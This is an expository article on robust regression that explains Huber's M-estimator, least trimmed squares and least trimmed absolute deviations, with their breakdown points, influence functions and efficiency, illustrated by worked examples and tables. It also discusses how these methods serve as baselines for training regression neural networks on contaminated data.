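# Least trimmed squares, least trimmed absolute deviations and Huber's M-estimator as baselines for learning with outliers

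## Outliers and the measures of robustness

Least trimmed squares (LTS), least trimmed absolute deviations (LTA) and Huber's M-estimator are methods for fitting a regression when some of the data are wrong. They belong to robust statistics, which studies procedures that give stable results even when the data depart from the assumed model. An ordinary fit minimises the sum of the squared errors. Huber's M-estimator counts large errors in proportion to their size rather than their square. LTS and LTA leave out the largest errors and minimise the sum of the squares (LTS) or absolute values (LTA) of the rest. Statisticians devised all three methods for linear models, but researchers who train neural networks on unreliable data now use them too, often as baselines for new methods.

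### Regression and the squared error

A regression model relates a response y to inputs x:

y = f(x) + noise

The function f may be a straight line with two coefficients or a network with millions of weights. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) treat a network as a nonlinear regression, y = μ(x, θ) + noise, where θ contains all the weights and biases.

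The residual of an observation is the observed response minus the predicted response. Least squares picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. People who train networks usually divide that sum by n, the number of observations, and call the result the mean squared error. If the noise follows a normal distribution, least squares is the maximum-likelihood fit, so there is little reason to use another method on clean data.

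Least squares is sensitive to outliers because it squares the residuals. Suppose nine residuals equal 1 and a tenth equals 100. The nine contribute 9 to the sum and the tenth contributes 10,000, so a fit that shrinks the tenth residual by making the other nine somewhat larger will have a lower loss. The derivative of r² is 2r, so an observation's pull on the fit grows with its residual, without bound.

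### Bad responses and bad inputs

An outlier is an observation that does not follow the pattern of the majority. How much harm it does depends on where it sits. Take ten observations that lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, …, 10. Add 100 to the response at x = 5, and the least-squares slope falls from 1 to about 0.4. Add the same 100 at x = 10, and the slope jumps to about 6.5. An error of size Δ in the response of observation i changes the slope by

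Δ (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input, so the same mistake tilts the line more the further out it occurs.

An error in the input can be worse, because it can move the point far from the other inputs. If the last observation, (10, 10), is mistyped as (100, 10), the slope drops to 0.06. The line now passes close to the bad point, whose residual is only about −0.6, while the correct observation (9, 9) has a residual of 3.8. Removing the points with the largest residuals would therefore delete good data first.

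Statisticians call an observation whose inputs lie far from the others a leverage point. Not every leverage point is an outlier. If the other observations follow the line y = x, one at (100, 100) also lies on the line and helps to determine its slope. Harmful leverage points can come in groups. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, simulated 30 good observations around the line y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones around the point (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 instead of 1, and its largest residuals belonged to good observations.

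Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, applies the distinction to neural networks and separates contamination of the responses from contamination of the inputs. The paper also distinguishes both from adversarial attacks, which are more familiar in machine learning. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input after training. The contamination studied in robust statistics is already in the data before training, and it usually affects only some of the observations, by any amount. The most similar problem in machine learning is data poisoning, where someone deliberately tampers with the training set.

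### Two ways to describe contamination

The standard model of contaminated data is a mixture of distributions:

(1 − ε)F + εG

Here F is the distribution the statistician has in mind, G is any other distribution, and ε is the contamination proportion. Each observation comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from G otherwise. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses this model to show that the average can be off by any amount, however small ε is. If F has mean zero, the mixture has mean ε times the mean of G, which can be arbitrarily large because G is unrestricted. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, puts the usual rate of gross errors in real data between 1% and 10%, which gives a realistic range for ε.

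The finite-sample version does not use probabilities. An opponent replaces any m of the n actual observations with arbitrary values, and we compare the estimates before and after. The contamination proportion is m/n. This description is cleaner for small data sets because, as Huber points out, 1% contamination means very different things in samples of 10 and of 1,000. In a sample of 10, the expected number of bad values is 0.1.

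### The influence function

One way to measure robustness is to add a tiny amount of contamination at a single point and see how fast the estimate moves. Write T(F) for the value an estimator gives on the distribution F, and δₓ for a distribution with all its mass at x. The influence function is

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". If a fraction t of the distribution is replaced by a point mass at x, the mean μ becomes (1 − t)μ + tx. Dividing the change, t(x − μ), by t gives the mean's influence function, x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median of a standard normal distribution, the influence function is about +1.25 for every x above the centre and about −1.25 for every x below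 it, however far away x is.

The sensitivity curve is a version of the influence function for actual data. It plots n times the change in the estimate when one made-up observation is added to the sample, against the value of that observation, where n is the sample size including the new observation. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits the curve to Tukey, around 1970.

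*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that if the influence function is bounded, so is the approximate bias in a neighbourhood of F. But the influence function is a limit as the contamination fraction t goes to zero, and real contamination is not infinitesimal. For this reason, Huber objects that a bounded influence function at the model does not guarantee stability near it, and that counterexamples exist. He argues that anyone who designs an estimator by its influence function should at least check its breakdown point.

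### The breakdown point

The breakdown point measures robustness to contamination that is large and as damaging as possible. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined it for sequences of estimators, in terms of distributions. Donoho and Huber (1983) gave the finite-sample definition that most people now use. For an estimator T and a sample X of n observations, the breakdown point is the smallest m/n for which replacing m of the observations with arbitrary values can move T(X) arbitrarily far. Least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible, because one bad observation is enough. This goes to zero as n grows, and most authors write it as 0%.

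The highest attainable breakdown point is about 50%. Adding a huge constant c to five of ten numbers gives a sample that shares five values with the original and five with a copy of the original in which every number is shifted by c. If an estimator could tolerate five replacements, its estimate for the new sample would have to be close to both the original estimate and that estimate plus c, which is impossible. This argument assumes equivariance, meaning that shifting all the data shifts the estimate by the same amount. The breakdown point is meaningful only under some such condition, because an estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) proves the general bound from this kind of structure.

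In a linear model the number of coefficients matters as well. Rousseeuw shows that with p coefficients the breakdown point of a regression-equivariant estimator cannot exceed

(⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1) / n

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 50 observations and 2 coefficients the bound is 25/50, or 50%, so such an estimator can survive at most 24 bad observations. With 50 observations and 20 coefficients the bound falls to 16/50, or 32%, and the estimator can survive at most 15.

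To illustrate the definition, we can compare the mean, the median and a trimmed mean on the numbers 1 to 10, where the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the rest. All three equal 5.5 at first. We then replace the smallest number with 100, then the two smallest, and so on, and repeat the exercise with 1,000.

| Numbers replaced | Mean (by 100) | Mean (by 1,000) | Trimmed mean (by 100) | Trimmed mean (by 1,000) | Median (by 100) | Median (by 1,000) |
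|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 105.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 205.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 304.9 | 23.3 | 173.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 404.5 | 39.0 | 339.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 504.0 | 54.5 | 504.5 | 55.0 | 505.0 |

The mean breaks down at one replacement. The trimmed mean withstands two, the number of values it can drop from the top, and breaks down at the third. The median breaks down at the fifth, which matches Davies and Gather's formula for it, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n.

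### Finite does not mean small

The median column also shows that an estimator can have a large error without breaking down. With four numbers replaced, the median rises from 5.5 to 9.5, almost the largest value in the original data. It has not broken down, because breakdown requires an unlimited error and the median is the same whether the replacements are 100 or 1,000.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, solve this problem by choosing an error η in advance and asking what share of the data an opponent must replace to move the estimate by at least η. Letting η go to infinity gives the classical breakdown point. In the example, the median has a classical breakdown point of 5/10, but three replacements are enough to move it by 3, so its threshold breakdown point for η = 3 is 3/10. They also define the m-sensitivity, the largest error that m replacements can cause.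 For the median in the example, it is 1, 2, 3 and 4 for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and infinite for m = 5. Their exact formulas cover estimates of location and scale, not regression fits, though the definitions would apply to any single number computed from a fit.

Regression gives a starker example. In the simulation with 20 bad observations out of 50, Rousseeuw also tried the repeated median, which has a 50% breakdown point. It estimated a slope of 0.30 when the true slope was 1. When Rousseeuw moved the bad cluster further away, the fitted line moved a little more towards it and then stopped. So the method did not break down at 40% contamination, but its estimate was still badly wrong.

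Huber argues that a high breakdown point in regression can make a fit fragile. Suppose half the observations sit at one end of an interval and half at the other. No method can then tolerate more than about a quarter of bad data, because that is enough to make up half the observations at one end. If the inputs are shifted by tiny random amounts, the best possible breakdown point rises to nearly 50%, although the data carry hardly any more information. A high-breakdown method achieves this by extrapolation. It may fit a line through the tight cluster at one end and follow that line at the other end, even if the observations there disagree with it. Small errors such as rounding can greatly change the slope of such a line.

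In his 2002 essay on Tukey, Huber calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5%. Rousseeuw, a leading promoter of high-breakdown regression, treats a good breakdown point as something like a necessary condition but says it is not sufficient. Their views are closer than they sound. Knowing that a method has a 50% breakdown point is not enough to tell how large its error is at 30% contamination.

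### Efficiency

Robust estimators are usually less precise than the best estimator on clean data. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by the estimator's own variance, both on clean data. For normal data, the best estimator of the centre is the mean. In large samples the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so its efficiency is about 64%. The median therefore needs about 157 observations to be as precise as the mean is with 100.

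Statisticians have long disagreed about how much efficiency under normal errors should count. Huber recounts that in 1914 Eddington recommended measuring the spread of data by the average absolute deviation, and Fisher replied, correctly, that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient when errors are normal. In 1960 Tukey showed that the average absolute deviation is more efficient when anywhere from 0.2% to 50% of the errors have three times the usual standard deviation. Two bad observations in a thousand are therefore enough to cancel the advantage of the root-mean-square deviation, and real data commonly contain more.

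Huber reports Tukey's view that, for someone who merely uses a method, all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same. That seems a sensible standard for comparisons that include outliers. Losing a few per cent of efficiency on clean data is worth accepting for protection against outliers. The median's loss of 36% is substantial, and it explains why so much of the later work looks for estimators between the mean and the median.

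### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an established method that researchers run beside a new one to measure the gain. A test error of 0.8 means little until researchers compare it with an older method's error, say 1.2 or 0.7, on the same data with the same network and contamination. Ordinary least squares is the obvious baseline, but almost any robust method will beat it when the data contain gross outliers, so a robust baseline is a fairer test.

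LTS, LTA and Huber's M-estimator now serve as baselines for regression networks. Ghosh and Jana, for example, propose a training method with a proven 50% breakdown point under their assumptions, and compare it with these robust losses and with the mean squared error. The results of such a comparison depend on the threshold that separates small residuals from large ones in Huber's loss, and on the trimming constant h, the number of observations that the trimmed losses keep. If 30% of the data are outliers and h is 90% of the sample size, then at least two ninths of the observations that LTS keeps are outliers, whatever the fit. A poor score for LTS would then reflect the choice of h more than any weakness of trimming.

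## Huber's M-estimator and the problem of leverage points, 1964 to 1983

Peter Huber proposed his estimator in 1964 for the simplest regression problem, estimating the centre of a set of numbers. He wanted a compromise between the efficiency of the mean and the robustness of the median.

An M-estimator minimises the sum of some function ρ of the residuals. Squaring the residuals gives the mean, and taking their absolute values gives the median. Huber's loss squares the small residuals and switches to linear growth at a threshold k:

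ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

The two pieces meet at k with the same value and slope. The derivative, ψ, is the residual clipped to the range from −k to k. With k = 1.345, ψ is 0.5 for a residual of 0.5, and 1.345 for residuals of both 10 and 1,000. The estimate T is the point where the values of ψ sum to zero. It equals the mean of the data after we move every observation further than k from T to the nearer of T − k and T + k.

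### The minimax result

Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe Huber's theory as a game. The statistician picks ψ. Nature then picks the error distribution, which must be standard normal except for a share ε of contamination. The statistician pays the asymptotic variance, which is n times the variance of the estimate in large samples:

V = E[ψ(r)²] / (E[ψ′(r)])²

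Huber required the contamination to be symmetric, so that bad values above and below the centre cancel on average. They can still inflate the variance. Against a clipped ψ, nature does the most damage by putting every bad value beyond the threshold, where it adds k² to the average in the numerator and nothing to the one in the denominator. The worst variance is therefore

[(1 − ε)A + εk²] / [(1 − ε)B]²

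where A is the average of ψ² over normal errors and B is the share of normal errors that lie within k of zero. Huber proved that no other ψ has a smaller worst case, provided that k solves

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The hardest error distribution to deal with has a normal centre and exponential tails. Loh shows that we also get Huber's clipped ψ if we minimise the estimator's variance on clean normal data subject to a cap on the influence function.

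Statisticians chose the usual setting, k = 1.345, because it gives 95% efficiency on normal data, not because of either argument. Putting it into the equation gives ε = 5.8%, so it is the minimax threshold for about 6% contamination. The table gives the best threshold for heavier contamination and the effect of leaving k at 1.345.

| Contamination | Best k | Efficiency on clean data | Worst variance, best k | Worst variance, k = 1.345 |
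|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.40 | 96% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 92% | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 88% | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 84% | 2.82 | 3.15 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 81% | 4.00 | 4.73 |

At 30% contamination, the default threshold k is about twice the best one, but the worst-case variance is only 11% higher. A badly chosen k does little harm as long as the outliers are symmetric and we know the spread of the good errors, but we can't safely assume either.

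### The threshold needs a scale

The calculations so far assume that the good errors have a standard deviation of 1. In practice k has to be measured in standard deviations, so we divide each residual by an estimate s of the spread and minimise the sum of ρ(rᵢ/s). Servotte, Raymaekers and Verdonck (2023) define M-estimators this way in *Smart initialisation and approximating loss function for robust regression*, using a preliminary robust estimate for s.

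If someone skips this step and applies a threshold of 1.345 to the raw residuals, the fit depends on the units. When the errors have a standard deviation of one metre and the data are in metres, the threshold works as intended. In centimetres, the same threshold equals 0.013 standard deviations, so nearly every residual lies in the linear part of the loss. In kilometres, it equals 1,345 standard deviations, so the fit is least squares, with no protection against any outlier smaller than that. Least squares gives equivalent answers in all three units.

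The fit in centimetres is almost a least absolute deviations fit, which minimises the sum of |rᵢ|. Dividing Huber's loss by k does not move its minimum, and the divided loss approaches |r| as k goes to zero. Rousseeuw traces the least absolute deviations criterion to Edgeworth, who in 1887 improved on a proposal by Boscovich. It needs neither a threshold nor a scale, but its efficiency under normal errors is 64%, the same as the median's.

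The scale estimate must itself be robust, because a large outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation and so raises the threshold. The usual choice is the median absolute deviation (MAD). We take the median of the residuals, find each residual's distance from it, and multiply the median of these distances by 1.483 so that the result matches the standard deviation for normal data. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, remark that a suitable scale is harder to find in regression, where there are no residuals until we have a fit. One solution is to compute the scale from a preliminary fit and hold it fixed. Loh also describes Huber's method of estimating the coefficients and the scale σ together, by minimising the sum of [ρ(rᵢ/σ) + a]σ for a suitable constant a. This keeps the problem convex, so any local minimum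 is also a global one.

### Outliers on one side

Real gross errors often lie on one side. A sensor saturates, or someone adds a zero. If all the bad values are far above the good ones, each pulls upwards with the full force k, and the estimate rises until the good values balance them. Its bias b then solves

(1 − ε) E[ψ(Z − b)] + εk = 0

where Z is a standard normal variable. The table gives the solutions, in standard deviations of the good data. For the last column we estimate the scale by the MAD of the contaminated sample, as we would have to in practice.

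| Contamination | Median | Huber, best k | Huber, k = 1.345, true scale | Huber, k = 1.345, MAD scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 2.63 |

The bias of the mean is unbounded in every row. The bias of Huber's estimate stays finite, but at 40% contamination it can exceed two and a half standard deviations. The last column grows so fast because outliers also inflate the MAD. At 30% contamination the MAD is 1.84 times too large, which raises the effective threshold from k = 1.345 to 2.47 and lets the outliers shift the estimate further.

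Collecting more data does not remove the bias. With 1,000 observations and 30% contamination, the standard error in the worst symmetric case is about 0.06, far smaller than a bias of 0.74 or 1.10. Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift by the same amount as the data. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, proved a minimax result that allows asymmetric contamination, using the mean squared error instead of the variance alone. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, found the best estimators for criteria that combine bias and variance.

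### From location to regression

Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, extended the method to linear models. The fit minimises the sum of ρ(rᵢ/s), and the coefficients solve one equation for each input:

Σ ψ(rᵢ/s) xᵢ = 0

If the errors are independent of the inputs, the covariance of the estimated coefficients equals V from the location problem times a matrix that depends only on the inputs. The choice of ψ affects only V, so the clipped ψ is still minimax.

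Huber also let the number of coefficients p grow with n, and found that his approximations matched simulations in most cases down to four observations per coefficient. Donoho and Montanari later showed that the estimator's robustness to outliers depends heavily on that ratio. They assumed normally distributed inputs with no bad leverage points, and let n and p grow together. With two observations per coefficient, the worst-case variance of even the best-tuned Huber fit becomes infinite at 19.2% contamination. In their simulation with 500 observations and 250 coefficients, outliers of size 100 gave a standard error of 1.8 at 5% contamination and 38 at 18.75%. In the location problem, by contrast, the worst-case variance is finite at every contamination level below 100%.

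The standard way to compute the fit is iteratively reweighted least squares. We start with an ordinary least-squares fit, compute the residuals and their scale, and give each observation the weight ψ(r)/r, where r is now the scaled residual. For Huber's loss the weight is 1 up to the threshold and k/|r| beyond it. We then refit with these weights, recompute the residuals and weights, and repeat until the coefficients stop changing. At that point the weighted least-squares equations are the same as Huber's, because the weight times the scaled residual is ψ(r).

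We can try this on the ten observations on the line y = x from the previous section. The good points fit exactly, so they have no spread to estimate, and we set the threshold at 1.345.

| Error in the data | Least-squares slope | Huber slope |
|---|---|---|
| Response at x = 5 raised by 100 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Response at x = 10 raised by 100 | 6.45 | 1.11 |
| (10, 10) mistyped as (100, 10) | 0.060 | 0.056 |

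Huber's method nearly corrects both errors in the response. When the bad response is at x = 10, it has a residual of 65 in the first least-squares fit, so its weight is 0.02 in the next round and 0.014 at the end. With the mistyped input, the method is no better than least squares. The least-squares line already passes close to the bad point, so that point keeps a weight of 1, while the correct observation (9, 9) gets a weight of 0.35.

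### Why one leverage point is enough

A better starting line would not have helped. At the solution, the sum of ψ(rᵢ)xᵢ must be zero. If the residual at x = 100 had size k or more, that point's term would have size 100k. The other nine terms can add up to at most (1 + 2 + … + 9)k = 45k, too little to cancel it. The fitted line must therefore pass within k = 1.345 of the bad point, whatever the y-values of the other nine points.

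The same argument works for every M-estimator whose loss is convex, symmetric and not constant. Replace one observation with the point (t, t²), keep the others fixed, and let t grow. Suppose the fitted intercept a and slope b both stayed between −C and C for some fixed C.

1. The residual of the bad point is t² − a − bt, which is at least t² − C − Ct for positive t. It goes to infinity.
2. Because the loss is convex, ψ never decreases as the residual grows. Because the loss is symmetric and not constant, ψ is positive for large residuals. So there is a number c > 0 such that ψ(r) ≥ c once r is large enough, and the bad point's term in the slope equation is at least ct, which also goes to infinity.
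3. The other n − 1 observations have not changed and the coefficients are bounded by assumption. Their residuals are therefore bounded, and so is the sum of their terms.
4. A quantity that goes to infinity plus a bounded quantity cannot stay at zero, so the slope equation fails for large t.

The coefficients are therefore unbounded, and the breakdown point is 1/n, the same as for least squares. The same argument covers least absolute deviations if we take ψ to be the sign of the residual, and several inputs if we put t in one of them and zero in the rest. Using a scale estimate does not raise the breakdown point, as long as the estimate stays bounded away from zero and infinity. Mizera and Müller trace this result to Maronna, Bustos and Yohai in 1979. The influence function is also unbounded. It is proportional to ψ(r)x, so clipping ψ bounds the effect of an extreme response but not that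 of an extreme input.

### The redescending alternative

Step 2 is the only place where the proof needs convexity. If ψ falls back to zero for large residuals, the bad point's term can vanish instead of growing. Tukey's biweight does this:

ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/c)²)² if |r| ≤ c, and 0 beyond

With c = 4.685, Tukey's biweight has 95% efficiency on normal data. An observation more than 4.685 scale units from the fit has no effect on it.

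However, the loss is no longer convex and can have several minima. In the example with the mistyped input, reweighting that starts from the line y = x gives the bad point a weight of zero and keeps the correct slope of 1. If it starts from the least-squares line, the bad point gets a weight of 0.97 and (9, 9) gets 0.11, and the slope settles at about 0.055. The total loss is about 3.7 at the good solution and 16 at the bad one, so the global minimum is the right answer, but reweighting from the least-squares line does not reach it. Mizera and Müller stress that results on the breakdown of such estimators apply to the global minimum. For the related Cauchy estimator with an estimated scale, they report examples in which moving a single response sends a local solution to infinity.

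### When the inputs are reliable

The proof assumes that an adversary can change an input. Mizera and Müller argue that this is the wrong model for a planned experiment, where the experimenter sets the inputs and only the responses can contain outliers. In that setting, Huber's estimator and least absolute deviations have a positive breakdown point, which depends on how the inputs are spread.

Adding a large multiple t of some line d(x) to the fitted line changes the least absolute deviations loss at each observation by about t|d(x)|. The loss rises at good observations and falls at bad ones whose responses lie far enough out in the direction of the change. The fit breaks down when, for some d, the sum of |d(x)| over the bad observations is at least as large as the sum over the good ones.

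For inputs 1 to 10, the absolute values of d(x) = x − 3 sum to 18 at x = 8, 9 and 10 and to 13 at the other seven points, so three bad responses are enough to break the fit. Two are not enough for any choice of d. The breakdown point of least absolute deviations is therefore 3/10, and by Mizera and Müller's theorem, Huber's is 3/10 or 4/10. If one of the inputs really is 100 and the others are 1 to 9, a single bad response at 100 is enough to break the fit.

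In large samples, the breakdown point of either method with an intercept is at most about 1/4, a bound that Ellis and Morgenthaler gave in 1992. Designs with evenly spaced inputs attain this bound, as do designs with half the observations at each end. A loss that grows more slowly, such as the Cauchy loss log(1 + r²), attains the highest breakdown point possible for the design, which can be close to 1/2 when the inputs are spread out.

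These bounds hold even when the opponent chooses the worst observations to corrupt. Later work shows that minimizing Huber's loss can find the right coefficients under much heavier contamination if the corruption doesn't depend on the inputs or the ordinary noise.

### Removing observations

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, studied how fragile a fit is when data are deleted rather than corrupted. They revisited a study of Progresa, a Mexican aid programme that gave cash to poor households in randomly selected villages. The original researchers had regressed household consumption on a treatment indicator and 16 other variables, in six data sets. Azar and colleagues counted how many observations they had to remove to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Trying every subset is impossible, so they used a greedy method that at each step deletes the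 observation whose removal brings the coefficient closest to changing sign. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the number needed.

| Households and period | Observations | Least-squares effect (pesos) | Removals to reverse it | Huber effect (pesos) | Removals to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, 8 | 10,781 | 16.53 | 224 | 14.16 | 570 |
| Non-poor, 8 | 4,543 | −5.53 | 5 | −0.52 | 5 |
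| Poor, 9 | 9,489 | 28.65 | 314 | 22.13 | 817 |
| Non-poor, 9 | 3,769 | 23.19 | 21 | 11.21 | 124 |
| Poor, 10 | 10,368 | 32.52 | 555 | 26.00 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor, 10 | 4,191 | 21.12 | 26 | 13.42 | 162 |

In five of the six data sets, the Huber fit needed two to six times as many removals. The exception is an effect that was not statistically significant to begin with. In a second study, of whether autocracies overstate their economic growth, the number of removals rose from 110 to 170 out of 3,895.

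Huber's loss suits these data because the outliers are in the responses. Each Progresa data set contains households whose consumption is more than ten standard deviations from the average, and the greedy method picked out many of the extreme ones. The treatment indicator takes only two values, so no household can have an extreme value of it. Azar and colleagues also prove that least squares is already stable when the data are independent and light-tailed, the inputs are not nearly collinear, and the removals are a vanishing share of the sample. Their simulations suggest that Huber's loss does not necessarily help under these conditions.

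The larger counts do not mean that the Huber fit estimates the same effect more reliably. For non-poor households in period 9, the estimated effect fell from 23 pesos to 11. Consumption has a long upper tail, and a fit that clips large residuals gives less weight to the programme's effect on the highest spenders. The estimate also depends on the threshold, which Azar and colleagues set to 1 in a formula that does not divide the residuals by a scale. The standard deviation of consumption ranges from 126 to 273 pesos, so the formula as written is nearly least absolute deviations. If their software rescaled the residuals first, as many statistical packages do, the threshold was one robust standard deviation, which gives a different fit.

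### Weights on the inputs

In the 1970s statisticians tried to repair M-estimators by reducing the influence of distant inputs directly. These generalised M-estimators use a weight w(x) that shrinks as x moves away from the bulk of the data. Mallows multiplied each term of the estimating equation by it:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ/s) xᵢ = 0

Schweppe also put the weight inside ψ:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ/(s w(xᵢ))) xᵢ = 0

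In Schweppe's version, the two weights cancel when the residual is small, so a distant observation keeps its full influence if it agrees with the fit. Mallows's version reduces the weight of good and bad leverage points alike, as Blatna notes in *Robust Regression*, and so wastes the information in the good ones.

Both versions bound the influence function, but neither has a high breakdown point. Maronna, Bustos and Yohai showed in 1979 that the breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1) for the generalised M-estimators then in use, where p is the number of coefficients. That is 33% for a straight line and under 5% for a model with 20 coefficients. The bound on influence also weakens as the model grows. According to Loh, when the errors are normal, the largest influence of a single observation is at least p√(π/2) divided by the average length of the input vector. For standard normal inputs that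 length is about √p, so the minimum grows roughly in proportion to √p.

*Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* shows that redescending versions can have a breakdown point that does not depend on p. The Cauchy version reaches a breakdown point of 1/2 when the residuals are suitably weighted.

Rousseeuw tested the older estimators in a simulation with 40% contamination, just above the most they can tolerate. Huber's estimator with k = 1.5 and the generalised M-estimators of Mallows and Schweppe all gave lines almost indistinguishable from the failed least-squares fit.

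Rousseeuw also tried a less obvious case, with 20 measurements of wood, six coefficients and four planted outliers, so the contamination was 20%, above the limit of 1/7, or 14%. The scaled least-squares residuals looked normal except at one observation, which was not an outlier, and the generalised M-estimators available to him gave essentially the same fit as least squares. He then stopped adding up all the residuals, which led to the trimmed estimators of the following years.

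## Least trimmed squares and least trimmed absolute deviations, 1984 to 1999

"Least squares" is short for "least sum of squares". Rousseeuw suspected that omitting the word "sum" had misled people. Almost everyone who wanted a robust fit had replaced the square with another function and still summed all n terms. In 1984 he instead changed how the squared residuals were combined.

His first proposal was least median of squares (LMS), which picks the coefficients that minimise the median of the squared residuals. For a straight line, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points. On the simulated data with 20 bad observations out of 50, where Huber's fit had coincided with least squares, LMS gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, compared with true values of 1 and 2. The fit did not change when Rousseeuw moved the bad cluster further away.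 On the wood data, the LMS residuals revealed all four planted outliers.

The weakness of LMS is that its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) of most estimators. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many observations instead of four, and the efficiency of LMS under normal errors falls to zero as the sample grows.

### The trimmed sum

The same 1984 paper contains a second proposal, least trimmed squares (LTS). It sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest and minimises the sum of the first h:

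r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

We can also describe LTS as a search over subsets. It computes the least-squares fit to every set of h observations and keeps the fit with the smallest sum of squared residuals over its own set. With h = n this is ordinary least squares. In the earlier example where (10, 10) became (100, 10), the other nine points lie exactly on y = x, so LTS with h = 9 fits them with zero residuals and recovers the correct slope.

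LTS converges at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, and its objective is smoother than that of LMS. The LMS objective is the squared residual of the middle observation, so its slope can change abruptly when another observation takes that place. The LTS objective is a sum of h squared residuals, so replacing one observation changes only one term. Rousseeuw considered the need to sort the residuals the main disadvantage of LTS, because it added to already long computing times. That objection faded, and Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, cite the convergence rate and higher efficiency as the advantages of LTS over LMS. They also warn that its guarantees hold only for the global minimum, which is hard to compute.

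Least trimmed absolute deviations (LTA) applies the same idea to absolute residuals and minimises

|r|₍₁₎ + |r|₍₂₎ + … + |r|₍ₕ₎

Hawkins and Olive (2002), in *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithms for High Breakdown Regression Estimators*, trace LTA to work by Bassett and Hössjer in 1991. Tableman worked out its large-sample theory for the location problem in 1994. Hawkins and Olive (1999) made the main case for using it in *Applications and Algorithms for Least Trimmed Sum of Absolute Deviations Regression*, arguing that LTA loses little efficiency on normal data, does better than LTS when the errors have a sharper peak, and can be computed exactly in much larger samples. It did not become popular, and Vidnerova remarks that practical econometricians have paid it no attention.

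Tableman (1994), in *The influence functions for the least trimmed squares*, showed that the half-sample versions of LTS and LTA have bounded influence functions, and that an observation far enough away has no influence. But a small shift in a central observation can change either estimate by a relatively large amount. For the numbers 0, 1, 1.9, 3 and 4 with h = 3, LTS averages the tightest three, 0, 1 and 1.9, and returns 0.97. If 1.9 becomes 2.1, the tightest three are 2.1, 3 and 4, and the estimate jumps to 3.03. LTA jumps from 1 to 3, while the median moves only from 1.9 to 2.1.

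### How many bad observations a trimmed fit survives

For a model with p coefficients, the breakdown point of LTS and LTA is the smaller of

(n − h + 1)/n and (h − p + 1)/n

provided that any p of the original observations determine a unique fit. If h is at least (n + p)/2, the first expression is the smaller one, and it is the formula that authors usually quote.

To see why the fit stays bounded under any smaller number of replacements, suppose an opponent replaces m observations, where m is at most n − h and at most h − p.

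1. At least h good observations remain. Their residuals from the original fit have not changed, so the original fit still achieves a trimmed sum below some number M that depends only on the good data.
2. The new fit minimises the trimmed sum, so its sum is also at most M. Each of the h residuals it keeps is therefore bounded.
3. At most m of those h observations are bad, so at least h − m ≥ p of them are good.
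4. A fit that stays within a bounded distance of p good observations has bounded coefficients, because those observations determine the fit.

The opponent can break either condition with one more replacement. With n − h + 1 bad observations, fewer than h good ones are left, so every fit must keep at least one bad one. If the opponent puts all the bad observations at (t, t²), a line with bounded coefficients has a trimmed sum of squares of order t⁴, while a line through the bad point has a sum of at most order t², so the fitted coefficients grow without bound as t grows.

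The other attack is the reason h cannot go much below n/2. The opponent takes p − 1 good observations, chooses an arbitrarily steep fit through them, and places h − p + 1 bad observations exactly on it. The h smallest residuals are then all zero, so the trimmed sum is zero and the estimator selects this fit over the right one. For a straight line, this takes one good point and h − 1 bad ones, or 29 bad points out of 100 observations when h = 30.

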